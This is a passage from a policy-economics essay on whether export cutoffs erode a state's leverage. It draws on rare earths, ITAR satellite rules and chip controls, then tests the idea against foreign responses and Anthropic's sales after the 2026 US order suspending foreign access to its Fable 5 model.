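Prices took much longer to settle. A kilogram of dysprosium oxide rose from $91 in January 2009 to $2,377 in August 2011 (Sanderson 2026, *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*). The embargo was only one cause. China was also limiting exports to the rest of the world, and Japanese companies made the price bubble worse by stockpiling heavily. The broader limits lasted until 2015, when China relaxed them after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

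These years of high prices also helped industries outside China that depended on rare earths, which China presumably did not want. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, compared industries by how much they needed rare earths and how easily they could replace them. Outside China, the more dependent industries produced more patents for using the metals efficiently, and their productivity and exports rose relative to other industries. An industry one standard deviation more dependent than average gained an extra 0.35 percentage points of annual export growth in 2010–2018, compared with 2002–2009. Similar industries inside China had no such gain.

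The reason is that most of these industries cannot easily replace rare earths with other materials, so when the price rises, they gain a lot from needing less of the metal per magnet or catalyst. In Alfaro and colleagues' economic model, other countries suffered considerable losses when technology was held fixed, but this innovation offset nearly all of the harm. The result depends on estimates of how easily firms can replace the metals, which come from patents because nobody has good data on what each industry spends. Still, the patent and export data are consistent with this result.

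Japan also spent public money on new supply. The government put together a package of just over $1 billion, which critics thought was too large, according to Terazawa, the official who compiled it, in Khaleej Times. In 2011 a state agency and the trading house Sojitz put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian company that mines at home and refines in Malaysia. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports has since fallen from 90 to 60 percent, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Struggling to Reduce Rare Earth Dependence on China* (2026). Japan's total demand is also 30 percent lower than in 2010, which the International Energy Agency credits to government policies developed with industry.

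With an elasticity of 3, the formula in the previous section implies that this fall in China's share would cut the cost multiplier for losing Chinese supply from about 3.2 to 1.6. But the average share understates Japan's dependence on China for the most important metals. Japan still gets almost all of its heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium and terbium, from China (RSIS, 2026), so the multiplier has hardly changed for a manufacturer that needs dysprosium.

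### The same chokepoint in 2025

While Japan was finding new mines, China extended its lead in the later stages of production, so buyers came to depend less on Chinese ore but more on Chinese factories. China's share of world rare-earth mining fell from 95 percent to about 60, but by 2024 it did 91 percent of the refining. It also made 94 percent of the strongest type of permanent magnet, up from about half in 2005.

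In April 2025, during a trade war with the United States, China began to require export licences for seven heavy rare earths and related magnets. Exports fell so sharply that some carmakers in the United States, Europe and Asia stopped production lines. Sanderson thinks the controls probably influenced President Trump's decision to reduce tariffs on China. If so, China gained more from this chokepoint in 2025 than when it first used it in 2010.

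In October China went further and claimed authority over some products made abroad with Chinese rare earths or technology. It suspended those rules after Trump and Xi Jinping met, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension for two months (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The April controls stayed in force. In January 2026 China also banned exporting goods with military uses to Japan, after Japan's prime minister said Japan would help defend Taiwan.

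China's total rare-earth exports nevertheless reached a record in 2025. After the first shortages, China approved enough licences for magnet exports to recover, while exports of the controlled metals fell. Foreign carmakers could therefore get finished magnets again, but foreign magnet makers had trouble getting the dysprosium they needed to compete. This resembles the theoretical model, in which the hegemon uses its power partly to keep alternatives small. Another possible motive, according to Sanderson, is that fighting in Myanmar had disrupted China's own supply of heavy rare earths.

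Applicants for the licences also had to explain in detail who would use the materials and for what, so Chinese officials may now know more about some Western supply chains than the companies in them do. Trade in a physical good can thus produce a panopticon effect if the seller's government requires enough detail in licence applications.

Other countries responded with funding. The US government committed almost $3 billion to rare-earth companies in 2025 and 2026. Firms have announced up to 50,000 tonnes of American magnet capacity, compared with current imports of about 3,000 tonnes, but they will probably not build all of it. The leading country's share of refining fell from over 90 percent in 2023 to 85 percent in 2025, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment put critical mineral security at risk*. New refineries take years to build, so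 most of that decline must come from projects that began before the 2025 controls.

### Satellites and a misleading market share

American export controls on satellites are a much-cited example of a restriction that backfired. In 1998 Congress reclassified satellites and their parts as weapons because lawmakers worried that American companies had helped China improve its rockets while investigating failed launches. From 1999 exporters needed State Department licences under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began to market an "ITAR-free" satellite, which buyers could launch on a Chinese rocket without American permission.

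American satellite manufacturers' share of the world market dropped at once, falling 30 percentage points to 45 percent in 2000, according to a study reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. The Space Review gives an average of 83 percent before the rules changed and 50 percent after, and says the rules were a significant cause but not the only one. In 2011, William Reinsch, a former head of US export administration, called the lost share permanent in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry*.

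Hoffner (2020) makes a strong case against this story in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*. The American share had nearly recovered by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, while the rules were still in force. The statistics also count a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three or more years after the order, so most of the drop in 2000 must reflect orders placed before the rules changed. The first ITAR-free satellite did not launch until 2005. Meanwhile, the dot-com crash had bankrupted several American satellite companies.

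The substitute did not last either. Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, had dropped its ITAR-free satellite line by 2013, and American investigators found that the line's most successful model had contained controlled American parts all along.

The rules may still have done harm. In a government survey, companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales to licensing problems from 2003 to 2006, about 17 percent of the industry's foreign sales, though they had an interest in looser rules. Chinese operators stopped buying satellites that were subject to the rules. The American share might also have risen above 69 percent without the rules. But anyone who judged the policy by market share in 2002 would have been badly wrong about 2013, and early estimates of what the Fable cutoff cost American labs could also be badly wrong.

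### Did chip controls help or hurt Chinese chipmakers?

In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, which had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. The department lifted the ban in July, after the company agreed to pay a $1 billion fine and replace its leadership. In 2020 Washington cut Huawei off from the most advanced foreign chip factories, and in October 2022 it restricted sales of leading AI chips and chipmaking machines to China as a whole.

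Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had spurred Chinese competitors. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, and in October 2025 he put it at zero. Huang is not neutral, since Nvidia wants to sell chips to China. The fall is also weak evidence about Chinese substitutes, because much of it came directly from the American ban on Nvidia's best chips and from Chinese pressure on companies not to buy the weaker ones. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a stronger chip, the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

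China's ability to make its own chips is a better measure. In 2023, three years after losing access to foreign factories, Huawei released a phone with a fairly advanced processor from the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. AI chips have been harder to produce in quantity. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 of them that year. SMIC also relied on imported machines, and Chiu judged that Chinese toolmakers could not yet replace them.

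China had wanted its own chip industry long before the ZTE case and set up a large national investment fund for one in 2014. The controls gave Chinese companies a much stronger reason to share that ambition. A Chinese AI lab that could buy Nvidia's best chips had little reason to put up with Huawei's. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* found that Chinese firms increased their research after the controls, which fits this explanation.

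The two sides of the dispute are therefore partly discussing different effects. The controls seem to have increased China's effort to make advanced chips but reduced its ability to do so, because they also withheld the machines needed to make them. Up to 2026, the lost ability seems to have outweighed the added effort for the best AI chips. That could change if Chinese toolmakers catch up, and they now have customers who would once have bought Dutch or Japanese equipment.

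### What made erosion fast or slow

Russia could change currencies within a year because the yuan and Chinese suppliers were already available. Japan's investment in Lynas began in 2011, but the company did not start separating heavy rare earths until 2025. Building a substitute is slow partly because new projects cost more to build and run. The IEA estimates that refining projects outside the dominant country have capital costs 20 to 150 percent higher and operating costs about 50 percent higher.

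High costs matter most when the restriction ends. Once China relaxed its limits and prices fell, the American rare-earth company Molycorp went bankrupt, while Lynas survived with help from its Japanese backers. A state that lifts a restriction can ruin the competitors that the restriction encouraged, unless a government supports them. This may be the main reason China's chokepoint outlasted its first use.

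Companies that could act alone adjusted faster than those that had to coordinate. A magnet maker could reduce its use of dysprosium on its own, but a bank gains little from a payment system that its partners do not use. Harming allies did less to erode a chokepoint than one might expect from the 2019 theory. European governments objected to the Iran sanctions but could not get their companies to use INSTEX. Allies had more effect on rare earths, where Japanese funders could support an Australian mine and a French refinery without first persuading the whole market to switch.

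By these standards, American leverage from hosted models should erode quickly for ordinary work. Open-weight substitutes already exist, customers can switch one at a time, and the June order affected allies as well as adversaries. Falling prices bankrupted Molycorp, but the return of Fable 5 cannot eliminate open-weight models in the same way, because downloaded copies keep working. American leverage should erode more slowly for the most demanding security work, where the substitutes are worse, and for agents that a company has built deeply into its systems.

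Compute is more like heavy rare earths. Few countries can make the chips or the machines that make them, substitutes need years of subsidy, and the dominant supplier can withhold the equipment that a competitor needs. Each buyer can switch suppliers without waiting for others, but there are almost no alternatives. A country's installed chips act as a stockpile, but they lose value as frontier models need more computing power. A country that rents cloud computing has no such stockpile.

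A country that replaces an American hosted model with an open-weight one could therefore repeat Japan's experience with rare earths. Japan found ore outside China but still needed Chinese processing, and a country running an open-weight model at scale would still need American chips.

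## How customers and governments responded to cutoffs in 2025 and 2026

By early December 2026, foreign customers had spent five months with the knowledge that a model they used could be cut off, as Fable 5 had been. Their politicians had complained loudly, but Anthropic's sales had kept growing. To test the erosion claim, we need to separate four kinds of response, because they affect American leverage very differently.

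A hypothetical hospital in Lyon uses an American model to summarize patient records. A French minister can protest on its behalf, or the government can announce money for a French model. Neither makes the hospital less dependent today, though the investment might in a few years. For now, the hospital can reduce what it would lose in a cutoff only by hedging or by moving the work off the American model. To hedge, it would install an open-weight model, test it on the records and keep it ready while the American model does the daily work.

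### Two Microsoft cases from 2025

Two earlier interruptions involved ordinary office software. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had switched to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft accepts that Khan lost access but says it never stopped serving the court as a whole. Public accounts don't make clear who decided to disconnect him. In October the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company the German government owns.

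In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds 49 percent. Microsoft then interrupted Nayara's email and other services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court and arranged email through the Indian company Rediff. It argued that Microsoft had acted on Microsoft's own reading of the EU sanctions, and that those sanctions did not apply in India. Microsoft restored the services by the end of the month and said it was discussing the matter with the EU. If the sanctions did prompt the interruption, a government other than the provider's own can also trigger a cutoff.

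The court's decision takes business away from Microsoft, but the court has only about 1,800 workstations. It also had unusually good reasons to leave, since Washington had also sanctioned several of its judges and could have sanctioned the whole institution. These cases made the news partly because the customers moved, and an organization that read about them but renewed its Microsoft licence would not have been reported on. The cases suggest that the direct target of a cutoff will go to some trouble to find a substitute, at least for something as replaceable as email. Most of Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026 were bystanders to somebody else's dispute and had less reason to expect a repeat.

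### Protest after 12 June

European politicians reacted to the June order within a day. Rennolds (2026) collected statements from seven of them in *'Wake-up call'*. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a nation that depends on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". The Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders demanded Fable 5 back and called for the Netherlands to develop its own models faster. Of the seven, only Benjamin Haddad, France's minister for Europe, was serving in a government.

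The European Commission responded with more restraint, saying that export controls should not be discriminatory and beginning to assess the effects on European users (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). President Emmanuel Macron told the G7 that the limits were a "bad thing" and in some respects "strictly nationalist", the Grenada Chronicle reported. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney blamed overreliance on certain models and said it was never a good idea to have only one option, according to Axios.

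Such statements are easy to make, and some of those in France were also campaign statements. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists another presidential candidate, Gabriel Attal, among those who called for AI sovereignty. Even so, the statements provide some weak evidence for one step in the erosion argument. In the theoretical model by Clayton and colleagues, a hegemon loses power because governments come to expect coercion, and Carney was evidently thinking about the next cutoff. Business leaders seem to have changed their expectations too. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty and is Accenture's chief technology officer, said almost nobody had taken the possibility of an American cutoff seriously "until this weekend" (Birchall (2026), in *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'*).

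Warner may have exaggerated a little. ORF Middle East reports that in April the White House blocked Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos Preview from about 50 organizations to 120. By May, officials in several countries were already worried about access. Comparing behaviour before and after 12 June will therefore miss anyone who started preparing in the spring.

People who shared the alarm recommended different remedies. According to The Decoder, Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy was struck that one foreign order could shut down a model overnight, but argued that digital sovereignty does not mean self-sufficiency. Ren Ito, a former Japanese diplomat who co-founded the Tokyo company Sakana AI, thinks most countries should not try to build a rival to ChatGPT or Claude. *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US* (Ito, 2026) recommends learning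 to evaluate many models and switch among them. A commentary from Australia's Lowy Institute recommends that Australia use its minerals and renewable energy to secure a place in the AI supply chain. That would give Australia bargaining power, but it would not help an Australian company that lost its model in the meantime.

### Investments that governments had already planned

The order did not cause the EU's technology-sovereignty package, the response that commentators mention most. Axios dates the package's launch to early June, before the shutdown. According to RUSI, it includes an open-source strategy and a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act to expand Europe's computing infrastructure. The Commission had promised that act in April 2025. The order may have made the package easier to pass, but that effect would be difficult to measure.

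The British case is less clear. Around the time of the suspension, a group of companies announced plans to design Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model", with partners including the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK. Companies of that size rarely agree on a joint project in a few days, so they had probably started planning before 12 June. The order could still have affected the timing of the announcement and the attention it got.

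Other national projects clearly predated the June order. France announced €109 billion of AI investment in February 2025, most of it private and much of that from abroad. Rohozinski notes that Switzerland released Apertus, an open model trained on its national supercomputer, in September 2025. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February 2026. Some of these governments may have been reacting to earlier American conduct, such as the chip controls. If so, the projects support the erosion claim in general, but they are not evidence about that order.

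The best candidate for a government policy that changed after the order is also British. Advisers to Andy Burnham, who later became prime minister, were developing an AI strategy to reduce Britain's dependence on large American technology companies, according to a Financial Times report that Kahn summarized on 2 July. The timing is consistent with a response to the order, but the strategy also covered worker retraining, digital markets and the local effects of data centres, so the advisers had many other reasons to want it.

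Even a new commitment may do little to reduce dependence. Gaia-X, a European data project whose backers include Airbus, has made slow progress, and critics say involving American technology companies diluted its original purpose. In Britain, OpenAI reportedly paused plans for a data centre earlier in 2026, citing regulatory uncertainty and high energy costs. Anyone training a sovereign British model would also have to pay similar electricity prices.

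### Surveys, usage and downloads

There is less evidence about what customers actually did. Kahn reported in early July that foreign customers, especially in Europe, now saw a need for fallback options, and that many more American companies were talking about open models. Arno Schäfer, chief executive of the Finnish cloud company UpCloud, told Birchall that the conversation about sovereignty had changed, and not only because of the order. Schäfer has a commercial interest in European customers moving to UpCloud, and talk about substitutes does not show that customers bought them.

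A survey by CUDO Compute, another cloud company, found that 46 percent of British organizations felt pushed by geopolitical instability to keep AI workloads in their home market, compared with 36 percent of organizations overall. But 43 percent put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty, and Warner said in late June that most executives made the same calculation. Keeping work in Britain is also a poor measure of independence from the United States, since Amazon or Microsoft may well own the data centre.

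Usage data are hard to interpret for a different reason: Chinese models were already gaining share before the cutoff. Their share of weekly traffic on OpenRouter had passed 45 percent by April 2026, after rising by about 2.4 percentage points a month for a year and a half. If that trend had continued, the share would have been close to 60 percent by October 2026 without any order. Only a share well above that would suggest that the cutoff had an effect. Price was an obvious cause of the earlier growth. Two Chinese models, from Xiaomi and Alibaba, led OpenRouter's coding rankings that spring, while programmers could use both for free in their development tools.

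Downloads are even harder to interpret. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and Singapore's national AI programme builds on it. But one engineer may download a model twenty times, while a ministry may download it once and run it for thousands of staff. Some downloads could also be serious hedges against a cutoff that never show up in traffic data, and others could be brief trials.

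The clearest case of workloads moving off Anthropic's models in 2026 was at the Pentagon, which labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows to other systems, Fortune (2026) reported. It could switch to other American labs, which a foreign ministry worried about Washington might not want to do. Still, if the Pentagon's figure is right, even a very large organization can replace most of its use of one lab's models within months when its leaders insist. Some of the foreign customers who stayed with Anthropic through the autumn could therefore probably have switched, and many must have thought the better product was worth the risk.

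### Anthropic's sales after the suspension

The best evidence against erosion is that Anthropic's sales kept growing. Its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). The suspension came in the last weeks of the second quarter, and revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third, the first full quarter afterwards (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Monthly sales also seem to have kept rising. Anthropic's annualized revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, had passed $47 billion before the order (Futurum Group, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that it was $65 billion in July and $80 billion by the end of October.

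These are worldwide totals, and American customers could have accounted for the growth. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). If the share was the same in the second quarter of 2026, foreign sales were about $3.9 billion and American sales $7.7 billion. If foreign sales had then stayed flat in the third quarter, American sales would have had to grow by 70 percent, to $13.1 billion. That is a large increase for three months, but total revenue had grown by 144 percent the quarter before. Foreign sales therefore probably did not collapse, but they may have stagnated.

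Anthropic's sales growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The slowdown does not show that foreign customers left. Very few companies could double their sales every quarter for long, and Anthropic may also have been short of computing power. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, which cost it significantly more than its multi-year contracts. A company usually pays such a premium when customers want more than it had planned to supply. On the other hand, Fable 5 was on sale throughout the third quarter and for only a few days in the second, which would have raised sales regardless of how foreign customers viewed the US government.

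A later fall in Europe's share of sales would have to be interpreted with the same caution. Anthropic said in June that its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year. That growth shows how quickly dependence was increasing before the order, but it isn't strong evidence of loyalty, because Anthropic's total revenue grew faster. Total revenue was about 13 times its year-earlier level in the first quarter and about 15 times in the second. Unless the two measures cover very different periods, the region's share was probably shrinking before anyone lost access to Fable.

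Anthropic told prospective investors about the order in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to list its shares. Reuters had already seen the prospectus, and Business Standard ran its report as *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic warned that the government could impose similar restrictions again and that this could harm its reputation with customers, whatever the eventual outcome. According to Reuters, the explicit warning about "material revenue losses" was instead about the February order telling federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and about the Pentagon's designation. Companies going public have legal reasons to list every serious risk they can think of, so neither warning is evidence that customers had left.

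*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned Beijing might limit access to American models if Washington restricted American AI companies' dealings with China. Such a limit would resemble the defensive ban in the theoretical model, in which a government keeps its own firms from using the hegemon's services.

Investors did not seem especially worried about the order. After the suspension, FutureSearch, a forecasting company, lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares before 21 May 2027 from about 88 percent to 78 percent. It thought the extra disclosure might delay the listing, and did not blame weaker demand. Its median forecast of Anthropic's market value 90 days after listing rose to $1.09 trillion. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and Sacra values it at $1.5 trillion. So far, the damage that erosion could do to an American lab through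 its investors has not appeared.

### How a customer can buy more and depend less

Sales figures also miss hedging, because a customer with a good backup can keep buying as much as before.

Suppose an insurer in Munich saves €4 million a year by using Claude and has no backup. A year-long cutoff would cost it €4 million. Over the next six months, it doubles its use of Claude, raising its savings to €8 million a year, and sets up an open-weight model that could preserve €6 million of that. A year-long cutoff would then cost it only €2 million. The insurer now pays Anthropic more, but a government threatening to cut it off could demand only half as much.

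Without the backup, the same growth would have doubled the government's leverage to €8 million. An insurer that doubles the value it gets from a model needs a backup that preserves half of that value to be no more exposed than before. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent at the end of September, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. If the value they got from its models grew in line with their spending, a typical customer would need a backup that preserved nearly 90 percent of that value to be no more exposed than in September 2025.

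This estimate is crude, because benefit is not exactly proportional to spending and the 900 percent includes American customers. An open-weight model could plausibly meet that standard for simple work, but probably not for agents without months of preparation. My best guess is that American leverage over foreign customers with demanding needs rose during 2026, despite the June order, and that leverage over customers with simpler needs was small to begin with.

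Ito argues that a customer who can switch easily among several frontier models is harder to coerce, because cutting off any one of them achieves little. Ito's company would presumably benefit if customers relied less on the big American labs. A second American lab is a good backup against an order like the one in June, but not against an order that covers every American lab. A cautious customer would therefore keep at least one model that the US government cannot switch off, and the most capable open models are Chinese.

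Kahn points out that Western companies using Chinese models risk embarrassment even if no data reach China, and that the US government might restrict American firms' use of these models. ORF Middle East expects American trade and security agencies to scrutinize countries that adopt Chinese models widely, much as they did with Huawei's telecoms equipment. The United States could thus use other kinds of pressure to discourage hedging. That would preserve some of its leverage over AI but also give allies another reason to want their own models.

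### The limits of an 18-day test

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when Anthropic switched it off. According to the MP Al Carns, British hospitals were piloting it. But hardly anyone could have rebuilt their daily operations around it, and customers went back to the model they had used the previous week or to a rival's. The suspension is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a company lost an agent that had processed its invoices for two years.

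It was also too short for many customers to change course. Talks to restore access began almost at once, so waiting was sensible, and large organizations often set their technology budgets once a year. A ministry that decided in July to add a second supplier might not sign a contract until 2027. Third-quarter sales would not show such slow responses, or hedges that customers had prepared but not used. The most useful evidence would be procurement rules that require a tested backup, or a second cutoff that did less harm than the first.

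By 2027, cheaper and better open-weight models will have given customers other reasons to switch. Comparing foreign and American customers could help separate the effect of these models from that of the order. Both groups lost Fable in June and can download the same substitutes, but foreign customers had more reason to fear another cutoff. If foreign sales growth lagged American growth by more after June than before, the order would be a likely cause.

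A second comparison would need foreign sales figures from several American labs. Foreign customers who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI would have been avoiding a company on bad terms with the US government, which would have kept much the same leverage over them, while customers who left both companies would have been avoiding the government.

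## Whether the fear of erosion restrains governments

A government that expects a cutoff to drive foreign customers away might decide against it. But even if cutoffs do drive customers away, governments might still impose them, because officials may not foresee the loss or may think the cutoff is worth it.

For the fear of erosion to hold a government back, four things have to be true:

1. A cutoff causes customers to find substitutes.
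2. Those substitutes reduce the government's leverage within the period its officials care about.
3. The officials who decide foresee this loss and bear some of it.
4. The loss is greater than what the cutoff would gain.

Officials could also hold back because they mistakenly fear erosion, but that restraint probably wouldn't last if customers stayed after a few cutoffs.

### Where the argument could fail

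Many customers would look for substitutes even if there were no cutoff, as the growth of Chinese models before June 2026 suggests. If a cutoff makes an insurer set up a backup in 2026 that it would have set up in 2027 anyway, the government loses only a year of leverage over that insurer. This objection is strongest for customers with simple needs, over whom the government had little leverage. A bank's security team that relies on the newest model has no cheap substitute, so it might need a scare before spending heavily on one.

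Leverage may also erode too slowly to matter to anyone now in office. In the 2021 collection, Drezner judged that China's rare-earth restrictions of 2010 had weakened its power to coerce in the long run. In 2025 China restricted rare earths again, and carmakers on three continents stopped production lines. Fear of erosion would therefore have been very premature in 2010. Leverage from AI models should erode faster, because customers can already download substitutes.

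Fear of erosion can restrain officials only if they foresee the erosion, which is hard to do in a hurry. Drezner notes that the first Trump administration neither anticipated nor intended that its measures would threaten to bankrupt ZTE and the Russian aluminium company Rusal. Officials who did not foresee what would happen to ZTE within weeks are unlikely to foresee what a German ministry will buy in three years. They also lose little themselves, because the labs lose the sales and later administrations lose much of the leverage.

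Officials and firms that stand to lose can object. When the United States first moved toward financial sanctions, Treasury officials resisted because they thought sanctions would be counterproductive. The Biden administration's 2025 chip plan left most countries some access, partly to limit protests from big American firms. Such restraint works only if the objectors have time to be heard.

The gain from a cutoff should be judged against the next-best measure, but in an emergency it can look almost unlimited. An official who believes that hackers are about to use a model against the banking system will not worry much about losing subscribers abroad. Yet the cutoff prevents very little if the hackers can get the same help from another model, and it gains at most two weeks of safety if the lab could fix the flaw in that time with the model still on sale.

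### Putting a price on the loss

Suppose a cutoff brings a one-off gain of B now and costs L every year from next year on, in lost leverage and lost sales. Let d be the discount factor, which is how much a loss of 1 next year counts today. If d is 0.9, a loss of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes next year and 0.81 if it comes the year after. The future losses add up to dL + d²L + d³L and so on, which equals dL/(1 − d). The government should therefore hold back if

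B < dL/(1 − d)

A patient government (d = 0.9) would go ahead only if the gain exceeded 9L, and an impatient one (d = 0.5) only if it exceeded L. If the cutoff would cost $2 billion a year, those thresholds would be $18 billion and $2 billion. Officials who expect to leave office soon may well behave like the impatient government.

This calculation assumes that the leverage would otherwise last forever. If it would lose 30 percent of its value each year anyway because rivals are catching up, the cutoff costs only 0.7L next year, 0.49L the year after, and so on. At d = 0.9 the threshold falls to about 1.7L, so the patient government in the example would now go ahead for any gain above $3.4 billion. A threat that could extract a concession worth 10 this year might also extract only 7 next year, which gives the government some reason to use its leverage early.

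Slow substitution also lowers the threshold. The table shows the effect if substitutes take five years longer to arrive, so that losses start in the sixth year.

| Situation | Threshold at d = 0.9 | Threshold at d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses start next year and never shrink | 9L | L |
| Leverage would shrink to 70 percent a year anyway | 1.7L | 0.5L |
| Losses start in the sixth year | 5.3L | 0.03L |
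| Both | 0.17L | 0.003L |

Drezner expects governments to be more reluctant to exploit a network when new technology could easily disrupt it. The formula suggests that this depends on whether a cutoff would prompt the technology's development. If it would, L is large and Drezner is right. If the technology is coming anyway, a government has less to protect by holding back, and the network's fragility gives it a reason to act now.

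Open-weight models improve whether or not Washington cuts anyone off, but European governments might fund a frontier lab of their own only if a cutoff alarmed them. Drezner thinks that technologies with massive fixed costs are harder to disrupt, and chipmaking has such costs. On this reasoning, the United States has more to lose by squandering its leverage over chips than over models that do ordinary office work.

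L is the hardest number to estimate, because much of the value of leverage lies in crises that may never happen. If there is a one-in-ten chance each year of a crisis in which the leverage would be worth $40 billion, and a cutoff would halve that value, L is $2 billion a year. Nobody knows those figures, but officials can see the immediate gain. I expect this to bias governments toward cutting off access.

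### What the cutoff is for

Erosion matters most to a government that wants a concession from another country. The government offers to restore access in return, and a target with a backup will concede less, as in the earlier example of the bank. A target without a backup would prepare one afterwards, so the government would get less in every later negotiation. The government can also usually choose when to make its demand, so it has time to think about the consequences.

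A government can deny others a dangerous capability even if they do not depend on it. Suppose a new model can find flaws in banking software and the banks need three months to fix them. A three-month cutoff succeeds even if every foreign customer has switched suppliers by the end, as long as no other model can find the same flaws before then. Existing substitutes are a much bigger problem because they can make the cutoff pointless from the first day.

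Denying access to frontier models might even preserve some leverage. According to an article in Chicago Policy Review, rivals can copy or distil a frontier capability once it is sold worldwide. Restricting the best models could protect the American lead, while selling lesser ones widely could keep foreign customers dependent. But restrictions that are too broad or unpredictable could push allies to build their own capacity or turn to China, according to the same article.

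Disciplining a domestic company is different because the government's power comes from jurisdiction. The US government would have the same power over Anthropic if every European customer left. Anthropic's fear of losing those customers makes the government's threats more effective. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the June controls as an existential threat to a company that had just filed to list its shares and faced aggressive rivals. The company would bear the loss first, though a government that values the industry's success would eventually share in it.

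Officials' statements about the June order fit denial and discipline. An administration official told the New York Post that exempting an ally would be "completely illogical" and that the order was about protecting American technology, according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026). In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a Hudson Institute report, Fried interprets the order as extending to AI models the policy of denying China advanced chips.

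Some evidence also suggests that the controls were meant to discipline Anthropic. A senior official blamed them on the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerability and said it had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, argues that the administration increases the pressure each time Anthropic refuses a request. David Sacks, however, denied that the controls had any connection with the earlier Pentagon dispute.

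Officials were apparently not trying to extract anything from other countries, so the order is a poor test of whether governments hold back from coercion, where erosion should matter most. A government could reasonably cut off a model it thought dangerous and still be wary of using the same power in a trade dispute.

### Threats, allies and adversaries

When a threat to cut off a service succeeds, the service keeps running. If the threat also stays private, other foreign customers don't learn of it and have no new reason to hedge. Fear of erosion should therefore discourage cutoffs more than it discourages threats, and a government whose private threats keep succeeding may look more restrained than it is.

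The June episode started with a private threat to Anthropic. An Anthropic source cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. (HSF Kramer's account links the 90-minute deadline to the later letter.) If the source is right, the deadline passed almost three hours before the letter arrived. "This was not something we wanted to do, but our hands were tied," a senior White House official told Politico. The officials may have partly created this constraint themselves, since a government that lets its deadlines pass will find the next one harder to enforce.

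Carrying out a threat can also make it easier to win compliance later. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI agreed to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 when the government asked. If Anthropic's example contributed to that decision, its effect counts as part of B, the gain from the cutoff.

The target also matters. Drezner's research on sanctions found that states are most eager to sanction the countries they are least likely to coerce. An adversary expects more disputes with the state pressing it, so it resists concessions that could weaken it in the next one. An ally worries less about this and concedes more readily, but good relations also discourage governments from threatening it. By the time Drezner wrote, American secondary sanctions had worked against European allies, while the financial sanctions on Iran and Venezuela had not.

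Drezner thinks that controlling a hub makes a state less reluctant to coerce its allies. The state loses less by coercing them and no longer needs other countries to join in. Rivals also find it hard to rescue the target, because they would have to build a competing network from scratch. This obstacle applies only partly to AI models, since China already publishes good ones.

Hosted models make allies even more likely targets. Anthropic already prohibits the use of its products from within China (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*), so Washington has little official access left to withdraw there. A cutoff therefore mostly affects friendly and neutral countries. These are the targets most likely to concede, but the United States also has the most to lose if they leave. A threat to a European ally over a digital tax, for example, might produce a quick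 concession followed by a decade of European spending on alternatives.

### What officials weighed before the order

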